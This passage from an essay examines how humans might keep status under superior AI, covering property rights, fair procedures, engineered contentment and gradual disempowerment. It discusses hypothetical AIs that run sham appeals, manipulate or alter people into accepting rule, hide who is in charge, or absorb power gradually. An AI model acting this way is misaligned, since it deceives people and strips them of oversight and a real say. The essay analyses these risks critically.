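However, AIs could have laws among themselves that left people out. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, points out that human societies give animals no legal protection beyond what human values lead them to grant. Chimpanzees could not have written a law that kept people out of their forests. A commenter under Hanson's post adds that ownership is a social and political convention, so whoever controls the conventions can change it. European settlers likewise enforced property law among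 themselves while they took other people's land.

The LessWrong post's answer depends on why majorities don't rob minorities more often today. Some reasons, such as a fear that one exception will lead to others, might apply to any group of agents. If those reasons keep the system stable, people could be fairly safe. If stability depends on human empathy or conformity, AIs may not have either. People could improve their chances by making their property hard to separate from the AIs' property, for example by owning companies jointly with them.

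This arrangement suits a world of many AIs with roughly equal power. A single superior AI would have no equals to punish it for breaking the law, so people would again depend on its goodwill. The risk is also greater for people living on savings than for people with jobs, because a worker who is robbed can earn more. If people did know how to make AIs respect property, they could presumably make them respect other rights too, including a right to vote, so it isn't clear why people should settle for property rights alone. Hanson's retired people would be safe, but they would have no say in how they were governed, and this kind of law wouldn't address their loss of rank.

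### Reasons, a hearing and an appeal

The psychologist Tom Tyler found that people obey authorities partly because of how those authorities treat them. For *Why People Obey the Law*, he interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984, and 804 of them again a year later, about everyday offences such as speeding and shoplifting. Those who regarded the police and courts as legitimate reported breaking the law less often, and this belief in their legitimacy predicted behaviour better than the perceived risk of getting caught. People's views of the authorities depended more on whether the authorities had treated them fairly than on whether they got the result they wanted.

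*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) summarises Tyler's view that people look for a chance to speak, neutrality, respect and an explanation they can understand. A superior AI could provide all four better than most governments. It could answer each resident's letter about the road individually and explain what new facts would change its decision. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) notes that a court-ordered change to an algorithm benefits every later case, whereas correcting one biased official among thousands leaves the others unchanged.

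Fair procedures could reduce people's loss of status, because a serious hearing shows them that they count. This is close to the recognition that Berlin thought people wanted. Hearings would also help the AI learn which complaints people felt most strongly about, and so avoid offering too little.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) tested whether people value such procedures for their own sake or only because they correct mistakes. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, they asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose one hiring system from each of eight pairs. They randomly varied who made the decision, what rights the applicant had, and whether the system wrongly rejected 10, 20 or 30 per cent of qualified people.

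| Change to the hiring system | Average rise in the chance that applicants chose it |
|---|---|
| A human decides, with the AI's help | 27 points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 29 points |
| A human reviews rejections on appeal | 16 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 13 points |
| The system explains its decision | 13 points |
| An independent body audits it for bias | 7 points |

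The value people placed on an appeal barely changed when the system made three times as many mistakes. It should have risen if they wanted appeals only to correct mistakes. This suggests that people want the right to appeal partly for its own sake, so they might still want it from an AI that hardly ever made a mistake. But the best system in the experiment still rejected one qualified applicant in ten, and the choices were hypothetical. The researchers also didn't tell applicants how well the appeals worked, so some may have assumed that a bad system would have bad appeals.

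Applicants valued a human decision-maker much more than any of the other rights, and both the appeal and the opt-out led to a human. The same result may not apply under a superior AI with the final say, because the last appeal would go to the AI or to another machine.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) objects that a fair procedure leaves open who sets the system's objectives and who has a voice in building it. The residents could get a patient hearing every year and never influence the AI's objectives. A defender could reply that few people in Chicago had written any laws either, and fair treatment still affected whether they obeyed. That is a good reason to expect less everyday disobedience, but speeding is very different from rebellion, and people in Chicago could vote for their lawmakers.

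An AI could keep people calm with sham hearings that never changed a decision. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people consider a decision fairer if they have had their say, even when they speak too late to change it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* insists that a second look at a decision must be more than "theatrical", but this would be hard to check. An AI that was nearly always right would reject nearly every appeal, and so would one that never read them. People would need some independent way to examine a sample of cases, perhaps with AIs unconnected to the first.

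### Making people content

The AI could also leave people's position as it was and change how they felt about it. It could persuade them that their role was a good one, alter them so that they no longer minded, or hide from them who was in charge. If this worked, people would feel no loss of status and would have nothing to fight about.

In the *Republic*, Plato recommended that rulers tell citizens that a god had mixed gold into the souls of those fit to rule, silver into their helpers and iron or bronze into farmers and craftsmen, so that everyone would accept their place. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), the government conditions children to be glad of the class they belong to. One of its Controllers defends this by describing an experiment on Cyprus, where 22,000 people of the highest class lived with no one below them. Nobody wanted the menial jobs. Within six years they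 were fighting a civil war, and after 19,000 had died, the survivors asked the Controllers to take over again. Huxley invented the experiment, but the Controller makes a serious argument that people left unconditioned will kill one another over rank.

Some of these methods would be more reliable than others. Persuasion wears off, so the AI would have to keep repeating it. Hiding the truth might work for decades and then fail suddenly, because a single leak would give everyone the same grievance at once. Altering people would last longest but would be the hardest to undo if it turned out to be a mistake.

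Many people would say that this kind of peace isn't worth having. Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person floating in a tank any experience she liked, while she believed it was real. He thought most of us would refuse to plug in, because we want to do things, not just feel as if we had done them, and to be a certain sort of person. A woman whom the AI had altered to enjoy being ruled would have real food and real friends, but her satisfaction with her position would not be evidence that the position was good.

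Making people content also carries a practical risk. If the AI misunderstood what was good for them, nobody would object and it might never discover its error. Complaints serve a purpose in politics similar to that of pain in the body. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly because nothing warns them to stop.

A defender of engineered contentment could answer that every society shapes what its children want, and that nobody chooses the wishes they grow up with. People's reluctance to enter Nozick's experience machine may also come partly from a preference for the familiar. When Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, many wanted to stay. People born into contentment under an AI might likewise want to keep the lives they have.

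Human wishes are never free of outside influence, but a mother who teaches her son not to envy the neighbours can still expect him to argue with her as a teenager. An AI that altered people so that they could never argue back would have chosen the terms of the peace for both sides. Milder proposals are easier to defend, such as Yudkowsky's idea of creating people who wouldn't feel overshadowed, or Bostrom's of letting people edit their own minds. A person who knowingly chose to stop minding the AI's superiority would at least have agreed to the change, provided she could change her mind later.

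### Losing a position without a fight

All these arrangements assume that people will at some point face a choice between accepting the AI's rule and resisting it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might never get that choice, because they could lose their influence through many small changes, even if no AI ever tried to seize power.

Governments and economies serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. States need citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and staff government offices, and this need helped to bring about public schools and wider voting rights. States that live on oil revenue tend to listen less to their citizens. If AI systems did most of the work and paid most of the tax, every state would be in that position.

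Each step would be a reasonable decision by somebody. A company that kept its human managers would lose business to one that didn't, and a minister who refused the AI's advice would write worse laws. People might try to protect themselves by having the state tax AI profits and share out the money, but they would then rely for their income on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps. The more wealth people lose to a limit, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and countries that kept their limits could fall behind those that didn't.

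In the milder outcome, called relative disempowerment, people stay rich and safe but no longer direct anything important. This is close to the central case. People might lose their influence in places where nobody votes. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real chatbot use, suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AIs before they compete with AIs alone. If the most successful teams are those whose human members let the AI's values replace their own, important work could drift away from human values while people still do some of it.

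If people lose their position gradually like this, a lack of conflict would not show that they had accepted the loss. A stolen election gives people a clear reason and time to protest, but a gradual loss gives them neither. People who still vote every four years might be unable to say when their votes stopped mattering, and by the time they noticed, they might have no chance of winning a conflict. Similarly, in the earlier example of shifting power, people whose strength fell in small steps never had a good moment to fight.

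The post on the Alignment Forum disputes this account. It argues that if AIs do what their owners want, the owners will receive the income from the AIs' work, and the leaders of a few powerful countries and companies will see any threat to their position and cooperate to stop it. Most people might lose influence, but a small group would keep it. The post gives a rough personal estimate that an outcome in which everyone loses power even though AIs are well aligned is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. If this estimate is right, conflict becomes more likely, because people would be subordinate to other humans, whom they could blame and perhaps defeat.

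Leaders may also keep their titles but lose their power. British officials still collect taxes in the name of the King, who has no say over how the government spends them. This comparison supports Kulveit and colleagues less than it first seems to, because English kings first lost power by force. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I in 1649, and its successors drove out James II in 1688. Later monarchs, knowing what had happened to those two, gave up their remaining power more peacefully.

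Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a more general criticism of this kind. He argues that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers, although disruptive technology has repeatedly led to organised resistance. He thinks at least some serious attempts at revolt are likely. He expects a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on AI, to face a bloc of people it has displaced, many of them skilled professionals who know how to organise. The conflict could come early, because people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. American votes against data centres are consistent with this. His historical examples support it less well, because the Luddites and the Swing rioters were fighting for their wages.

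Another reply is that people could deal with problems as they appear, perhaps with AI's help. That depends on how long they have. *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* points out that "gradual" here means slower than a sudden takeover, and that the whole process might still take only a few years. People would also need to still be able to act on what they notice, and the objection to the adviser arrangement is that they would lose this ability.

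Finally, some people doubt that a peaceful loss of power would be bad. European aristocrats lost most of their power as industry grew, but many stayed rich, and hardly anyone now thinks they should have kept it. However, that power went largely to other people who had a claim to it. Whether an AI could have such a claim depends on whether its interests matter morally. If they don't, people would lose power and nobody would gain it.

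People who drift gradually into a subordinate role never get a moment to decide whether they want it, so a society worried about this could schedule one. The AI's authority over each field could expire every ten years unless people voted to renew it, and enough people could stay trained to take over if the vote failed. The AI might still persuade them to renew it every time, but they would have had a real chance to refuse.
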